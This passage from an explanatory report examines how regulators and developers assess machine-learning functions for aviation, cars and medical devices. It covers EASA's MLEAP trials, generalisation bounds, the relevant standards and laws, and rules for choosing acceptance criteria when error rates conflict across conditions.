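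The larger network might be too slow for a cockpit, where text has to appear almost immediately, but the team did not test its speed. The team also considered Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of speech, but noted that it sometimes produces whole sentences that nobody said. A plausible but invented instruction could be more dangerous for a pilot than a garbled one.

### The cost of repeating the training

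In its guidance, EASA asks applicants to analyse whether training produces a similar function when the training data change slightly. The obvious test is to remove some examples, retrain and compare the results. For the speech systems, the team estimated that a single training run on its server would take 2,000 days. It trained a smaller version in ten hours, but that version got practically every word wrong, so testing its stability would have been meaningless.

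An auditor who wants to repeat the analysis needs access to the applicant's computers or equally expensive ones, which is a serious obstacle to independent checking. For the damage detector, the team repeated only the last stage of training, which takes minutes, and treated the earlier stage as fixed.

The team trained a classifier of heart rhythms many times, leaving out a single recording each time. Accuracy hardly changed on the training data but varied by around 10% on the test data. Test results for one trained version may therefore be a poor guide to how the next version will perform, even if the developers train both on almost the same data.

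### Damage inspection and the choice of pass mark

Airbus had 28 training photographs showing 440 lightning strikes. The original detector found seven of the 11 strikes in the test photographs. If the strikes were independent, its true detection rate could be anywhere between about 31% and 89%. They are probably not independent, because all 11 appeared in three photographs.

The team then tried newer networks from the same family, known as YOLO. The table shows how many of their alarms were correct and how much damage they missed.

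| Network | Correct alarms, dents | Dents missed | Correct alarms, strikes | Strikes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, small | 69.4% | 35.7% | 69.9% | 50.0% |
| YOLOv8, small | 86.3% | 15.1% | 98.9% | 61.5% |
| YOLOv8, large | 88.5% | 20.3% | 90.1% | 84.6% |

The newer networks were clearly better at finding dents, though the best of them still missed about one in seven. For lightning strikes, the team concludes that the newer design meets the target because 98.9% of the small version's alarms were correct. But that version missed eight of 13 strikes (61.5%), so it did not meet the target as the project itself describes it, which is to detect all or most of the damage. The team acknowledges that the network struggles to find every strike, but could still count the result as a success because the target was worded in terms of "accuracy". A limit on the miss rate would have prevented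 this.

This comparison used 1,044 photographs for dents and six for strikes. These numbers match the validation sets listed in EASA's slides, not the test sets, so the results may somewhat overstate performance.

The effect of adding altered copies to the training data is also unclear because there were so few strikes. Average precision, which combines correct alarms and misses over all thresholds, fell from 54.5% to 39.9%, but the share of strikes found fell only from 50% to 46.2%, a difference of less than one strike. The team recommends collecting more real photographs.

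Giving every inspector an LED lamp might improve dent detection more than doubling the dataset would. The original detector had an average precision of 69.3% for dents lit by such a lamp and 54.5% for other dents, because the beam changes shape where it falls on a dent. When the team removed 60% of the photographs from the last stage of training, the results for dents in ordinary light hardly changed. Neither lamps nor more photographs are likely to bring that network to 95%.

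### Proofs and simple disturbance tests

Numalis, one of the firms in the team, has a tool that tries to prove that a network's answer stays the same under every disturbance of a given type. The team used it on a network that recognises craters in photographs from space. When every pixel could change by one brightness level out of 255, the tool's more precise method proved the answer stable for 1,212 of 1,312 images. With two levels, the number fell to 157. The method overestimates what a disturbance can do, so the network's answer may also be stable for images where the tool found no proof.

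The team could prove much more when it considered a specific physical fault, the bright streak that gamma radiation can leave across a camera image. It allowed only the pixels along the streak to change, but by any amount, and still obtained a proof for half of the images overall. The share was 68% for one class and 25% for the other.

The damage detector was far harder to analyse. To make the calculation feasible, the team replaced a formula inside the detector with a simpler one and retrained the network. On a small test set, average precision fell from 66.9% to 14.6% for lamp-lit dents and rose from 52.1% to 80.1% for the others. The retrained network would therefore be useless for inspections with a lamp. The tool showed that the network's answers for existing detections were stable if nearby pixels changed by one level, but it gave no meaningful result for larger changes.

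The team learned more by blurring or brightening the 522 test photographs of dents in steps and measuring the original detector's performance at each step. Performance on dents in ordinary light collapsed at most levels of blur. On lamp-lit dents, it held up under slightly more blur before also falling sharply. The intended operating domain includes outdoor inspections, so brightness and camera shake are ordinary conditions for this detector. These tests require no proof technique, and their results are already a reason to reject the detector.

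### Why ACAS Xu is an easy case

ACAS Xu keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. Its designers worked out the best response to each type of encounter in advance and stored the results in tables with about 600 million entries. The team studied neural networks that replace the tables to save memory.

The tables have only seven inputs: the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, the previous instruction, the distance, two angles and two speeds. The five possible instructions are to do nothing or to turn gently or sharply to the left or right. The designers use 45 small networks, one for each combination of the first two inputs.

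The inputs are few and have known ranges, so developers can list the conditions in the operating domain and cover them systematically, which they cannot do for photographs of aircraft. The tables give the right answer for every entry, so there are no annotation errors, and developers can compare the networks with the tables as often as they like.

This also explains the project's most encouraging result, which concerns generalisation bounds. Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters and more than 13 million training examples. The classical bound from the section on statistics, with 32 bits per parameter, then limits the gap between training error and true error to about 10 percentage points. For a dent detector with seven million parameters and 3,659 photographs, the same formula gives more than 14,000 points. The team computed more refined bounds and found the same contrast:

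| Use | Parameters | Smallest bound after training | Largest bound after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage inspection (dents) | 7 million | 15 | 4,642 |
| Speech recognition | 310 million | 7 | 16,425 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 0.008 | 0.1 |

These numbers are upper bounds on the gap in average loss, so a bound of 7 is vacuous if the loss can never exceed 1. The team estimates that networks as large as those for speech and damage would need more than a billion training examples for the bounds to be useful. Even for ACAS Xu, the result depends on the choice of bound. The team retrained one of the networks and computed nine bounds for it, of which only four were below 1.

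Such bounds are informative for small networks, but regulators have two reasons not to accept them. The theorems assume that the training examples are random draws from the encounters the drone will meet, whereas the table is a grid that gives rare and common encounters equal weight. Developers who have the complete table also have little need for a bound, because they can check the network against every entry directly.

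A low average loss does not guarantee the right instruction either. The network estimates a score for each of the five options, and the drone follows the one with the lowest score. The scores of two options can differ by only 1%, so the team warns that errors above 0.2% could change the instruction. In a simulated encounter, one network selected a sharp turn to avoid a distant aircraft where the table specifies a gentle one. Errors are also likely where the table changes abruptly, such as when the other aircraft passes directly behind the drone and its angle jumps from one end of the scale to the other.

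Some apparent errors are harmless. If another aircraft approaches head-on, turning left and turning right may both avoid it, but the table lists only one answer and the test counts the other as wrong. The team suggests recording acceptable second choices.

### Two remedies for unbalanced instructions

In most encounters, the right instruction is to do nothing, so a network could achieve a low average error while handling the turns badly. The team tried two remedies on one of the 45 networks. The first gave the do-nothing examples less weight in training. The second added examples of turns by interpolating between neighbouring table entries that call for the same turn.

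Neither remedy clearly improved generalisation. Eight of the nine bounds stayed the same, and the ninth rose from 2.2 to 2.5 with the changed weights and to 5.2 with the added examples. This is weak evidence against rebalancing, because the team kept the network design and the number of training examples constant, and several of the bounds depend on little else. The bounds also apply to the average loss over all encounters, not the loss on the rare ones that rebalancing is meant to improve.

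A more relevant test would count how often each version fails to order a turn when the table requires one. As with the photographs of celebrities, a useful rebalancing could look like a mistake if judged only by an average. The team leaves open whether the remedies make the networks more stable or robust.

Installing the networks in a drone would also make the task harder, because the trial assumed a single intruder with a known position, speed and heading. In flight, sensors measure these values with some error, and a learned function may be needed to detect the other aircraft. The table does not give a correct output for cases where the drone fails to detect an aircraft.

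### Low criticality and simulated roads

Another way to make an early approval manageable is to choose a function whose errors do little harm. Collins Aerospace, an American supplier of aircraft systems, did this with a small network that advises on the cruise level. The US Federal Aviation Administration agreed a means of compliance for the network, meaning an accepted way to show that it meets the rules. At a low criticality level, an applicant has to show much less than for a function that steers the aircraft. The agreement is therefore a useful precedent for small advisory functions, but it does not establish what evidence would be enough for a network that avoids collisions.

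Researchers in Sweden attempted a more dangerous function, but only in simulation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete assurance case for the learned component of SMIRK, a demonstration system that brakes for pedestrians. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The researchers kept the operating domain small and required the training data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Their pass criteria include separate limits for missed pedestrians, false alarms and misses over several consecutive images. The last limit is sensible for a braking system, because a detector can recover after losing a pedestrian for one frame but may not if it loses her for a full second.

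SMIRK also has a runtime monitor, a second network that rejects images unlike the training data. The monitor protects against braking for strange objects that the detector misclassifies as people, but it might also reject a correct detection of a pedestrian in an unusual costume, in which case the car would not brake. Testers therefore have to measure the miss rate of the detector and the monitor together.

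The case shows that a small team can connect every requirement to data and test results, and anyone can inspect the argument because the code is public. But the training and test images came from the same simulator, so even perfect results would not measure the difference between simulated and real pedestrians.

### What practitioners find difficult

Developers of commercial systems rarely publish their assurance cases, so interviews are one of the few sources on how these developers work. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten practitioners who develop learned functions for critical uses in the car and telecommunications industries. Their paper, *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, identifies 17 challenges in six groups.

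Several of the reported problems concern the data. The practitioners interviewed lacked guidelines for selecting training examples and often had no clear description of the operating domain that the examples should cover. Without defined limits, a runtime monitor cannot check whether a car has left that domain. The practitioners also mentioned the extra computation that monitors need and safety standards that do not suit learned functions.

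Ten interviews are too few to show how common these problems are. But the MLEAP team, which had two years, detailed guidance and access to Airbus's data, also found no dependable way to decide whether a dataset was complete. Better project management alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

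## What standards and laws require

The main laws and standards for learned functions require developers to control their data, test the finished function and justify the results, but almost none sets an error rate the function must achieve. For aviation, EASA has published a formal proposal for new rules, NPA 2025-07, and a more detailed concept paper. SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing a joint aerospace standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Car makers can use ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, and builders of industrial safety equipment can use ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor, TS 22440. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues guidance on medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act applies to many sectors.

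| Document | Data | Accuracy, robustness, generalisation | Fairness | Sets a pass mark? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07 | Represent operating conditions; independent datasets | Verified performance and robustness, then monitoring in service | Control of bias, especially with personal data | No | No, a proposal |
| EASA concept paper | Complete and representative | Measured performance, bounds on generalisation, resistance to disturbances | Avoidance of unfair bias | No | No, guidance |
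| ED-324/ARP6983 | Quality criteria for each dataset | Model meets its requirements before and after installation | No separate process | No | No, a draft |
| ISO 21448 | Scenarios for known and unknown hazards | Remaining risk within stated criteria | No separate requirement | No, the developer does | Voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Properties such as completeness and independence | Safety requirements for the learned part | Bias as a source of unsafe errors | No, the developer does | Voluntary |
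| TR 5469, TS 22440 | Control of risks from poor data | Methods that depend on the technology and its use | Not a main subject | No | Voluntary |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Represent the intended patients; separate test data | Test results with their uncertainty | Results for groups of patients | No | No, guidance |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | Rules for collecting new data | Limits for each update, set in advance | Groups considered in each update | No, the manufacturer does | Guidance is not; an authorised plan is |
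| EU AI Act | Relevant, sufficiently representative, as free of errors as possible | "Appropriate" accuracy and robustness | Examination and reduction of harmful bias | No | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |

Guidance and standards that are not legally binding can still affect manufacturers. US law requires a manufacturer to persuade the FDA that its device is safe and effective, so a manufacturer that does not follow FDA guidance has to do this in some other way. After an accident, a court may treat an ISO standard as a measure of what a careful manufacturer would have done.

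### Aviation: detailed objectives and few methods

EASA published NPA 2025-07 in November 2025. It covers systems that assist or cooperate with people, and EASA presents it as aviation's response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the comment period closed in March and that, as of September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will then adapt the general rules to individual fields of aviation.

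EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal would require organisations to define the operating domain and ensure that their training, validation and test data accurately represent it. They would also have to keep the datasets independent, set measurable performance indicators and watch for deviations in service. The proposal would prohibit functions from continuing to learn during operation. Developers would have to train each new version offline and introduce it through a documented change process.

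EASA's plan for this rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, builds on Issue 02 of the agency's concept paper, which sets out the technical objectives. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, summarises these objectives from the point of view of aircraft and equipment manufacturers. Applicants should choose suitable performance measures and test the model on independent data that reflect operating conditions. They should quantify how far performance could fall on new inputs, and show that the model withstands small disturbances as well as adverse or abnormal situations. They also have to show that moving the model from the training computers to the aircraft's hardware does not degrade it.

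The generalisation objective is the hardest to meet with a large network. The bounds that EASA's MLEAP project computed for speech recognition and damage inspection were too loose to be useful, so in practice an applicant would have to rely mainly on tests.

Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, note that EASA sets objectives without prescribing the tools or methods for meeting them. Applicants are free to choose their own, but they cannot know in advance whether EASA will accept their evidence. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), applicants have to show that the operating domain contains no safety gaps. Checking the domain cell by cell soon becomes impractical, because dividing each parameter into ten ranges produces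 ten million cells for seven parameters and 10²⁰ for twenty. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (August 2026) found no comprehensive process in the literature that satisfied EASA's requirements for both completeness and representativeness.

EASA handles bias against people in a separate ethics assessment. In the slides *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller links EASA's objective on unfair bias to the AI Act's duty to examine data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights. EASA (2026) regards fairness as especially important where a system influences safety-related decisions or uses sensitive data. Ethics and data quality problems can overlap. If a cockpit speech recogniser performed worse for pilots with a particular accent, the data would fail to represent operating conditions and the function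 would also treat a group of people worse. The applicant would have to address the same gap in both assessments.

EASA released the proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. Issue 03 extends the guidance to what EASA calls advanced automation, in which the human user may be at a remote location or absent. It is still a proposal, and even the final version would not bind applicants.

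### The limit on critical functions

Aviation engineers assign each item of equipment a development assurance level from A to E. Level A is for items whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones and D for minor ones. Under Issue 02, EASA initially accepts learned functions only if they contain no items at level A or B. According to Halldale, EASA also describes NPA 2025-07 as "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems". Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition of ED-324, the industry's own draft, will also cover only levels C and D, and that the working group, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

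The usual safety targets for large aircraft show why the line falls there. A major failure may happen at most about once in 10⁵ flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10⁷ and a catastrophic one once in 10⁹. By the $3/p$ rule, demonstrating the first target takes 300,000 hours of operation without a failure. A hundred airliners each flying 3,000 hours a year would accumulate those hours in one year, but they would need a century for the second target and 10,000 years for the third. The targets apply to failures of aircraft systems, not single components, but they indicate how much of the case could rest on testing.

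The limit may become more flexible. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mefby's unsigned essay on the opening chapters of the proposed Issue 03, describes a "net safety benefit". If a learned function demonstrably makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower the function's required assurance level by one, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The idea is reasonable for a function that warns of dangers pilots now miss. But an applicant would need good evidence about the function's errors to demonstrate the benefit, and the lower assurance level would then require less evidence.

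ED-324 is late. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026, but at the end of October EUROCAE's page for working group WG-114 still listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and a report on example uses should follow in June 2027. EASA wants the standard in time for its own rulemaking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) objects that the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on testing the model that flies.

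### Cars and industrial equipment

Functional safety standards traditionally deal with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a fault, because the function is not good enough for the situation. The crash in Tempe was of this kind, because the software suppressed braking as its designers had intended.

ISO 21448 classifies situations by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers reduce known hazards by improving the function or restricting its use, and they search for unknown ones through test drives, simulation and analysis. They have to set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk and turn it into a validation target, such as a number of test hours without a dangerous event. The standard gives methods for choosing these values but lets developers decide what they are.

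ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the same approach to learned functions in road vehicles. It treats a dataset like a component, with its own requirements, design, verification and maintenance. Developers have to trace the function's safety requirements to required properties of the data, including completeness, representativeness and the independence of the datasets. For example, if a detector has to find children at night, the developers must also set a requirement for images of children at night, which would make an omission easier to notice. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full international standard.

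ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is a technical report for all industries and contains no requirements. It classifies learned functions by their influence on safety and by whether existing safety standards are sufficient for the technology. Influence ranges from functions that can make safety decisions themselves to functions that the rest of the system prevents from affecting safety. Existing standards may be sufficient, they may need to be supplemented with known methods, or there may be no adequate set of methods. A pedestrian detector that can trigger the brakes is in the category with the greatest influence, and because it is a deep network, existing standards alone are not sufficient for it. The report also discusses ways to limit the damage a learned function can cause, such as supervision by a simpler conventional function. TS 22440, a three-part technical specification still in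 development in 2025, turns this advice into requirements and adds further guidance and worked examples. Like the other ISO documents, it is voluntary unless a contract or regulation makes it compulsory.

None of these documents treats equality between groups of people as a goal in itself. A developer who follows them should discover a high miss rate for children, because it is a hazard, but could accept a small difference between groups if the total risk met the criterion.

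### Medical devices that change after approval

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance covering the whole life of devices that contain learned functions. It recommends that manufacturers describe where their data came from, how they assigned the correct answers and how well the data represent the intended patients. It also recommends that they keep test data separate from training data, and report performance with confidence intervals and for relevant groups, such as those defined by sex, age, race or ethnicity.

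The draft sets no minimum sensitivity. However, most devices with learned functions reach the US market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, so the earlier device's performance becomes the benchmark. A low benchmark makes approval easier, and it may not be relevant to a use that no earlier device had.

Learned functions also change more often than most devices, and a manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under the FDA's final guidance of December 2024 on predetermined change control plans, the manufacturer can instead submit a plan with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can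 make those changes without a new application. It may not release an update under the plan if the update fails the plan's tests.

This arrangement suits the evidence that retraining can change a function's outputs even when the data hardly change. Its value depends on the benchmark each update must meet. If a plan lets each update raise the miss rate by up to one percentage point over the previous version, then after five updates the rate could be five points higher than in the version the FDA examined, without breaching the plan. Comparing each update with the original version prevents this, as does a fixed upper limit on the miss rate for every group of patients.

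### Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its technical requirements on high-risk systems. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. The data must also suit the geographical and practical setting where people will use the system. A developer who sells a function in Norway therefore cannot rely on Spanish data without considering how conditions in the two countries differ.

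Article 10 requires data to be only "sufficiently" representative, and it allows several datasets to meet the requirements in combination. A developer can therefore add rare conditions to the training set and keep a test set that resembles actual use. A requirement for strict representativeness would rule out the extra night images that Rolf and colleagues' formula calls for. The phrase "to the best extent possible" similarly allows for annotation errors, but does not specify how many are acceptable.

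Developers must also examine their data for biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps against them. This duty covers a detector that misses more children than adults. However, the Act does not require equal miss rates or specify whether developers should equalise errors, improve results for the worst-served group or set a limit for every group. Nor does it explicitly prohibit levelling down.

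To find such biases, developers may need data on people's ethnicity or health, whose use EU data protection law normally restricts. Article 10 makes an exception where processing the data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system. Developers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, not pass them on, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The exception partly solves the problem of missing group labels by providing a legal basis for a labelled validation set. Age and sex are not specially protected categories, so comparing children with adults does not require the exception.

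Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. The developer must state the system's accuracy, and the measure used, in the instructions. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in itself and its surroundings, and the Act mentions backup systems as a way to achieve this. The article covers adversarial inputs under cybersecurity and requires measures against them where appropriate. It does not specify how much ordinary accuracy a developer may give up for resistance to attacks. Generalisation is not a separate requirement, but a function that does well only on its training data would hardly have an appropriate level of accuracy in use.

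### Dates, products and missing standards

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for products. A 2026 amendment, part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly and 2 August 2028 for learned functions in products that already have their own safety laws. The listed uses include safety components in the electricity supply and the triage of emergency patients.

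The 2024 text divides those products into two lists. For the first, which includes medical devices, lifts and toys, Articles 10 and 15 apply directly to learned functions that serve as safety components and need an independent assessment. For the second, which includes cars, aircraft, trains and ships, the articles do not apply directly, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes new rules under each sector's existing laws. EASA's NPA 2025-07 is an example of this indirect route. Articles 10 and 15 therefore do not apply directly to the pedestrian detector in a car, even though its errors can kill people. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to the second list.

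The indirect route lets specialists adapt the requirements to their field and avoids two sets of approvals for one product. But each sector adopts the requirements on its own schedule, so the general duties may apply to aircraft or cars years after they apply to hospital triage software.

Harmonised standards should supply the detail that the Act leaves out. If a developer follows one whose reference the Commission has published, authorities presume that the system meets the corresponding requirement. The *Data and data governance guideline* (December 2025) from AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI, still listed the European standards on dataset quality and on bias as under development. Late standards were one of the Commission's reasons for proposing the delay. There is a European technical report on the subject, which iTeh's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context*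 describes as an information framework with common terminology. A technical report does not create a presumption of conformity, so developers who follow it still have to argue that their data are good enough.

### AMLAS, from requirement to argument

Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, sets out a method for making that argument. It is not a regulator's document, but Bezzecchi and colleagues name it among the sources for ED-324, and the SMIRK team used it for the assurance case of their pedestrian-braking system. AMLAS has six stages. An invented example is a car that must stop for a pedestrian from 50 kilometres per hour. Braking at 7 m/s² takes about 14 metres, and a delay of half a second adds 7.

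1. **Scope.** Engineers work out what the system needs from the learned function. Here the detector has to recognise a pedestrian at least 21 metres away.
2. **Safety requirements.** They turn this into measurable requirements for performance and robustness, for instance a miss rate below 1% at that distance in every permitted combination of light and weather.
3. **Data.** They derive requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data. The images must include pedestrians at 21 metres and beyond in each combination.
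4. **Learning.** They train candidate models, choose one and record the reasons.
5. **Verification.** They test the model on data that played no part in its development. At 95% confidence, the requirement takes about 300 encounters without a miss for each combination.
6. **Deployment.** They test the model in the car, with its real camera and computer, and plan how the system will respond when the model fails or the car leaves its operating domain.

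At each stage the engineers also write down a claim, the evidence for it and why that evidence is sufficient. Templates show how the claims fit together. A reviewer can start with the claim "the detector is safe enough for this car" and trace it to a particular test set. If the test at stage 5 fails, the engineers can use the same links to find which earlier decisions they need to review.

AMLAS exposes gaps in an argument but does not fill them. It does not supply the 1% figure, for example, and a well-structured argument can rest on a poor requirement. People who write an assurance case also tend to look for evidence that supports it. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although engineers had recently completed a safety case for the type. Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that work on the safety case suffered from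 a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. An independent reviewer who tries to refute the argument is therefore as important as the template.

### Process rules or numerical pass marks

Two manufacturers could follow the same standard and document their data equally well, yet one could accept a detector that misses 10% of children at night while the other allows at most 1%. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) criticises AI regulation for lacking verifiable risk thresholds. It cites DO-178, the aviation standard for conventional software, as evidence that quantitative thresholds are possible even for highly complex systems.

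The comparison with DO-178 supports this argument less than it seems to. The permitted failure rates in aviation apply to aircraft systems, and DO-178 does not convert them into a failure rate for software. It prescribes activities that become stricter as the consequences of an error worsen. One reason is that nobody can test software long enough to show such low failure rates, as Butler and Finelli calculated. DO-178 does set a numerical target for how much of the program's structure the tests must exercise. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can exercise all of a neural network's structure, so meeting this target means little for a neural network.

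The FAA's objection to ED-324 is more persuasive because it concerns what applicants have to measure. The FAA expects them to define requirements for each system's precision, its behaviour inside and outside the operating domain, its expected error, the confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to disturbed inputs and the completeness of its data. They then have to show that the installed system meets those requirements. A careful process makes a good function more likely, but only measurements of the finished function show whether the process worked. Applicants still choose the required values, which they have to agree with the regulator.

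Defenders of process rules reply that no single number would suit every use. EASA wants the amount of assurance to match both the safety risk and how far people rely on the system. A detector that misses 1% of pedestrians could be acceptable in a slow shuttle with a good radar but unacceptable in a fast car with only cameras. A general limit would either keep the shuttle off the road or endanger people near the car. A fixed test also encourages developers to optimise for it, as shown by the defences that failed under stronger attacks.

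This is a good argument against setting one number for all learned functions, but a weaker one against setting numbers for a particular use. In 2024 NHTSA adopted a standard for automatic emergency braking that requires cars to avoid hitting pedestrian dummies in a series of track tests, by day and in the dark. Such tests exclude bad systems with little effort, though 20 successful runs would only show that the failure rate on the track is below about 14%. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles mentions 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion. Demonstrating that rate by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, so a manufacturer also needs the kinds of evidence that process rules produce.

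Article 9 of the AI Act requires developers to test high-risk systems against measures and probabilistic thresholds that they set themselves before testing, so they cannot choose a threshold to fit the results. How much this achieves depends on who reviews the thresholds. The FDA reviews the limits in a change plan before authorising it, and the FAA agrees the means of compliance before it approves a function. For most of the uses that the AI Act lists directly, developers assess their own compliance, so a lenient threshold may go unchallenged until an authority inspects the system or somebody is hurt.

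## Setting acceptance criteria when the qualities conflict

An acceptance criterion is a measurable condition that a function must meet before anyone may use it. Laws and standards mostly leave the numbers to developers, who must then choose between versions that are better in different respects. For the invented pedestrian detector discussed earlier, version A is the original, and the developers trained version B with more night images.

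| | Misses by day | Misses at night | Misses in 10,000 encounters, 10% at night | Misses in 10,000 encounters, 50% at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.5% | 4% | 85 | 225 |
| Version B | 0.8% | 2% | 92 | 140 |

If a share $q$ of encounters happens at night, the two versions miss equally many people when

$$0.5\% + 3.5\%\,q = 0.8\% + 1.2\%\,q \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q = \frac{0.3}{2.3} \approx 13\%$$

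Version A misses fewer people overall below that share, and version B misses fewer above it. Developers could choose the version with fewer total misses, but this is only one of several defensible rules.

### Four ways to choose

Counting misses is the simplest **weighted sum**, in which every miss has the same weight. With 10% of encounters at night, it selects version A. But cars may drive faster on empty roads after dark, so a miss at night may do more harm. If a miss at night counts $w$ times as much as a miss by day, version A scores $45+40w$ and version B $72+20w$, so B has the lower score and is selected once $w$ exceeds 1.35. A small change in $w$, which nobody can measure precisely, can therefore reverse the decision.

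The same happens with resistance to attacks. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, an ordinarily trained network classified 94.8% of unaltered images correctly but none under attack, while the best adversarially trained network classified 93.7% and 73.7% correctly. The adversarially trained network makes fewer errors overall if attackers alter more than about 1.5% of the inputs. Developers cannot know that share in advance, and attackers are likely to target any weakness they find.

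A weighted sum also permits any miss rate at night if the daytime results are good enough. A version that missed 0.1% by day and 7% at night would have 79 misses and rank above both A and B, but people who walk after dark would bear the risk.

A **minimum for every stratum** prevents this. If the detector may miss at most 2.5% of pedestrians in each condition, only version B qualifies. But another version that missed 2.4% both by day and at night would also qualify, and it would miss 240 people in 10,000 encounters. These limits determine which versions are acceptable, but the developers need another rule to choose among them.

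The third rule selects the version with the **lowest worst-group error**, which is again version B. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) compares this rule with one that equalises error rates, using the COMPAS records with groups defined by race and sex. Under the worst-group rule, group errors ranged from 29.5% to about 32.5%. Equalising the rates raised every group's error, including the highest, to between 38% and 39%.

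Several versions can share the same worst-group error and differ elsewhere. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) breaks the tie by minimising the second-highest group error, then the third, and so on. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) considers only versions that cannot improve for one group without getting worse for another. With either refinement, the rule still ranks a version with 1.9% misses in both conditions above version B. If 10% of encounters are at night, that means 190 misses per 10,000 encounters instead of 92, and all the additional ones happen by day. Even the lowest achievable worst-group error may be too high for anyone to use the function.

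The fourth rule, from British safety law, is that risk should be **as low as reasonably practicable** (ALARP). *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) traces it to the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which obliges employers to protect their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes the two thresholds that many industries use. Risk above the upper one is unacceptable. If the risk is between the two, the company has to keep reducing it until the cost of a further measure is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

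The ALARP test is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose a thermal camera costs €300 per car, or €3 million for 10,000 cars, and would prevent one death, which the authorities value at €2 million. The camera fails an ordinary comparison because it costs more than the benefit is worth. Under ALARP, the manufacturer has to fit the camera unless it can show that paying one and a half times the benefit is grossly disproportionate, which seems unlikely.

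*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) warns that ALARP may be both too rigorous and too lax for new technology. It can require further reductions when the risk is already tolerable, and it can allow a product whose risk is too high if there is no practicable way to reduce it yet. The upper threshold prevents the second problem, provided that a regulator enforces it. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) compares options using model risk, defined as the expected harm from wrong or misused outputs, and includes the benefits of using the model. Such a comparison should also include using no learned function.

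| Rule | Choice at 10% night encounters | What it permits | Who bears the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A, if all misses count equally | A high miss rate in a rare condition | People in small or low-weighted strata |
| Minimum for every stratum | B | Any miss rate up to the limit | Everyone, up to the limit; groups hidden inside a stratum may bear more |
| Lowest worst-group error | B | More misses in total | People in the better-served strata |
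| ALARP | Neither, until the developers have looked for affordable improvements | Risks that cost too much to reduce | People whom it is expensive to protect |

These rules work best together. A limit for every stratum should come first, because reducing harm elsewhere does not compensate the people whom the function fails to protect. Among the versions that meet every limit, developers can choose the one with the least expected harm and then use ALARP to decide which further measures to add. The worst-group error is most useful until a version meets them all, because it shows where to collect data next.

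Cresswell advises developers to rank the qualities by importance before they build anything, so that the ranking cannot depend on which version they like. A version that changes to satisfy one criterion has to pass all the others again. Cresswell describes an imaginary bank whose reviewers approve a credit model as fair. The developers then retrain it to protect customers' privacy without repeating the fairness test, and the new model disadvantages women.

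### Proving that version B meets the limit

Version B's 2% miss rate at night comes from 20 misses in 1,000 encounters. That is below the 2.5% limit, but the 95% upper confidence bound is 2.9%, so the test does not show that the true rate meets the limit. For the bound to fall below 2.5%, B could have had at most 16 misses in 1,000 encounters. If the observed rate stayed at 2%, the developers would need about 2,750 encounters, with 55 misses.

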